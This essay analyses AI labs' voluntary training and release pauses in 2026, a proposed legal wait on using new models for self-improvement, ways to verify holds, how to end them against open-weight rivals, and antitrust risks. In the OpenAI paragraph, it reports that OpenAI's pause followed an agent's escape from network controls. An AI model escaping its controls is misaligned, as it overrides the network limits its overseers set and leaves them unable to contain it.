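In November 2026 Anthropic restricted itself in several ways without an agreement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company would extend its pretraining delay of at least six weeks if it was dissatisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The company also moved staff into security work and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

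Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause would last until the company became better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic also postponed its own staff's full use of one frontier model.

Google did not follow Anthropic in pausing. Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts other outlets' articles, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google claimed that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, led an index of coding agents. Anthropic did not immediately end its pause, so a company can evidently hold back for at least a few weeks while a closed rival sells new models. The test was short, though, and Anthropic was still earning money from its older models.

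ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei published his essay. This counts against the claim that shareholders would punish any company that waited. It does not show that the delay caused the rise, because Anthropic had gone public only eleven days earlier and many things can move the price of a new share.

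Like Anthropic, OpenAI restricted both training and deployment. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra and paused some internal training because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the pause in training and testing OpenAI's most capable models lasted 11 days and followed an agent's escape from network controls on 20 September.

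Amodei does not support a complete halt. He calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the position with rough probabilities, arguing that stopping alone is a bad choice if Anthropic thinks events have an 80% chance of going well when it leads and only 60% when someone else does. But every company can think this about itself. The argument also applies much less to a release hold, which does not stop training.

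### A legal limit on self-improvement

In the essay's most specific proposal, Amodei wants Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A release hold does not address the danger of such use. According to Freedom Bunker, a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety research. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's version is experimental and applies after the company trains a model that "advances the frontier".

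The rule limits how a company uses a trained model internally. A company could obey it while selling the model to the public, and could start training another model during the wait as long as the first model did not help train it.

A 60-day wait would slow research by less than 60 days, because older models could continue the work. If a new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *W* days loses

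*W*(1 − 1/*s*) days.

If the new model would double the speed of research, a developer loses 30 days by waiting 60 days, and 7 by waiting 14. If it would make research ten times as fast, the losses are 54 and about 13 days. The rule therefore has little effect while models help only slightly, and a much larger one as self-improvement speeds up. It also limits how often one model can help build the next, to about six times a year with a 60-day wait and 26 times under Anthropic's 14-day rule.

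This would partly close the loophole in a release hold. After a 60-to-90-day wait, a company that withheld a model for four months would have only one or two months left to use it in research. A law would also bind American companies that had not joined any agreement, but not Chinese ones.

### Can outsiders tell whether a company is waiting?

Closed developers cannot easily verify that a competitor has delayed training. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. From outside, this would look the same as a deliberate delay. A third commenter thought that an employee would expose a fake pause. That is plausible, but it is weak protection for a competitor deciding whether to wait as well.

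Releases are easier to monitor because a general release is public. Outsiders can't tell whether a company is holding back a finished model or is just between products, but they don't need to know that to catch a breach. The main exception is private access, since a member could quietly sell the model to a few large customers and describe them as security testers. An agreement should therefore require members to report everyone who receives access.

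| Measure | What it restricts | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Training | Very little |
| Anthropic's pause on general releases | Deployment | Any public breach |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of a new model in AI research | Very little |
| OpenAI's 11-day pause | Training and testing | Very little |
| OpenAI's withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deployment | Any public breach |
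| White House accord | Neither; it covers internal controls and auditing | Depends on what auditors publish |

In June, Anthropic proposed a global mechanism to slow or pause AI. Scientific American reports that all the leading laboratories would have to take part and would need a credible way to show they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the company wanted to slow down.

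Evaluators inside the companies could check what the public cannot see. METR has reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Mowshowitz welcomes such access but writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully delivered the employee-like access it promised, partly because each wants to protect its intellectual property. To verify an agreement among competitors, evaluators would need to see at least the training schedule, who has access to withheld models, and how much computing power those models use.

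The White House accord of September could help to create such checks. Amodei writes that it advocates industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. But it does not require holds or slower training. It fits the pattern Barrett described, since six companies with very different interests signed a document that required little of them.

### What the agreement would have to specify

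A promise to withhold models with "dangerous cyber capability" would be too vague. Members would need to name a specific skill, such as gaining full control of a computer through previously unknown browser flaws. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking is more detailed than most definitions, but it still refers to attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". Companies under commercial pressure could disagree for weeks about how many systems count as "many" and which ones count as "hardened".

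Testers should compare against the best downloadable model at that skill. They should remove its refusals and give it good tools and enough computing time, because attackers would do the same. If another closed company reaches the same capability, the hold should continue, and the members should invite that company to join.

The agreement would need a separate rule against publishing weights with the covered skill while the hold lasted. Otherwise, a member that also publishes weights, as OpenAI and Meta have done, could release such a model, end everyone's hold, and so leave the agreement without formally breaking it.

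A general benchmark would be a poor test of when the hold should end. For example, a closed developer might have had a model in April 2026 with an unusual ability to write browser exploits, and agreed to withhold it until an open-weight model matched its general score. If Kimi K3 matched that score when its weights came out on 27 July, the hold would have ended then. But Kimi K3 could not write comparable exploits, and GLM-5.3, which could, came out only around 28 August. The hold would have ended about 32 days too early, which is more than a third of the 90 days a maintainer might have to repair a flaw.

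The opposite error is also possible. If a developer published an open-weight model trained mainly for hacking and mediocre at everything else, a general benchmark would keep the hold in force even though attackers already had the skill. Meanwhile, customers and most defenders would go without the closed model. Testing for the dangerous skill itself avoids both errors.

Closed developers should not run that test themselves. A member that wanted to resume sales, or one campaigning for restrictions on open weights, would have a reason to find that the open-weight model had caught up. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI are better candidates because they can test both models with the same tools. They would need to test the withheld model at the start of the hold and keep the result confidential, so that no company could change the comparison later.

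Even a good test may not clearly show which model is better. On ExploitBench, for instance, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 12.2% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 13.7%, with 410 attempts each. If the attempts were independent, the true difference could plausibly be from about 3 percentage points in GLM-5.3's favour to 6 in Mythos Preview's. The uncertainty is probably greater, because the models made repeated attempts on the same flaws.

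If keeping the hold requires testers to show that the closed model is still better, this result ends it. If ending the hold requires them to show that the open-weight model is within 3 points, the hold continues. Members should decide which proof to require before they know which company the choice would favour. They could, for instance, end the hold when the open-weight model's measured success rate reaches 80% of the closed model's in a test of an agreed size. GLM-5.3 reached 89%, so it would have met that threshold.

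The members also need to decide how quickly to act on a test result. Every day after a dangerous open-weight model is released, attackers can use it while many defenders still lack a better closed one. Testing can start before the weights are released, so testers could often have a result ready on release day. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were available, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about two weeks before publishing it. Members should still wait for the weights before acting, since a publisher can postpone or cancel an announced release.

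If a member disputes the result, briefly continuing the hold is safer than releasing the model immediately. A panel might have 14 days to decide, with the hold ending automatically if it doesn't. Closed developers would lose at most two weeks of sales through a mistaken objection. After a mistaken release, they could switch the model off again, but by then users might have caused harm and rivals might have collected outputs for training. To discourage groundless objections, the member that lost the dispute could pay for the repeat test.

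### A fixed term or one that ends with the open-weight model?

A fixed term is simpler because nobody can argue about the date, but it will usually be too short or too long. In the earlier example, each month of delay prevented 10 units of harm and lost 4 units of public benefit, and a defence that took three months was worth another 60. With a six-month lead, a fixed four-month hold is worth 84 units, and a hold that lasts until the open-weight model arrives is worth 96. With a two-month lead, both are worth 12 to the public, but under the fixed term closed developers lose sales for two months after the open-weight model arrives, with no further benefit to the public.

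The comparison changes if the model is more useful, so that the public loses 12 units of benefit a month instead of 4. Each month of holding the model back after the defence is complete then does net harm. With a six-month lead, a fixed three-month hold is worth 54 units, while waiting for the open-weight model is worth 48. A hold without a maximum length could also last for years if open-weight developers fell far behind.

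Knowing when the agreement will end also affects whether members keep it. If it ends with an open-weight release that nobody can predict, companies will find it harder to plan a release of their own just before then. A fixed end date removes that uncertainty. An announcement by an open-weight developer removes most of it, but perhaps only for the last two weeks, when less is at stake.

The members would avoid the worst errors by ending the hold when the open-weight model appears or at a maximum date, whichever comes first. They could base the maximum on how long defenders said they needed, and extend it only by a new decision. The maximum might be four months for browser flaws. For biology, where useful defences may take years, the members would have to justify each extension mainly by the harm they expected to prevent during that extension.

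### Would the agreement be legal?

An agreement among competitors to withhold finished products is legally risky in the United States because, under the Sherman Act, courts treat some agreements to restrict output as illegal without studying their effects in detail. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's warning in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

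An agreement made for safety reasons may still violate antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the legal test is whether an agreement harms competition, and it is up to Congress to decide whether competition itself is undesirable. AI developers who agreed not to sell a model because selling it was dangerous would face a similar objection.

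If Anthropic decides by itself to withhold a model and Google then does the same for its own reasons, there is no agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a conspiracy claim must include facts that suggest an agreement, beyond parallel behaviour. That is an obstacle for the four consumers who sued over the alleged slowdown pact on the basis of public statements.

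Anthropic uses this freedom when it publicly promises to match its competitors' precautions, which gives them a reason to adopt some without negotiating. But a public promise that invites rivals to restrict sales together could still attract regulators' attention, and companies that avoid talking to one another can't settle the details of a shared test or end date. Sharing safety research and information about attacks is much less risky than agreeing when to sell.

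A government could solve the problem by requiring the wait by law, as Amodei proposes for the use of new models in AI research. Companies would then follow the same rule without needing an agreement. Or Congress could exempt a specific arrangement from antitrust law. There is a precedent from 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement on medical supplies. Participants received a defence against antitrust claims for actions within the approved plan.

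A similar exemption for AI should cover only the chosen capability, be open to any developer that accepts the terms, and expire when the hold ends. Government lawyers could attend the meetings and forbid discussion of prices or customers. A broad permission to "slow AI" would be much easier to abuse, since the largest companies could use it to protect older products or delay a smaller rival.

The Trump administration made that objection when it called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging". Freedom Bunker reports a related concern from the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam about Amodei's proposed law. He thinks the leading companies would help write rules that only they could afford to follow, and that Amodei has not explained who would control the regulators. A hold that ends when an open-weight model arrives is less vulnerable to the moat-digging complaint, because its members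 cannot prolong it to keep that competitor out. The members would still gain if they also persuaded the government to restrict open-weight releases, so an exemption should not protect joint decisions about whether outsiders may publish their models.
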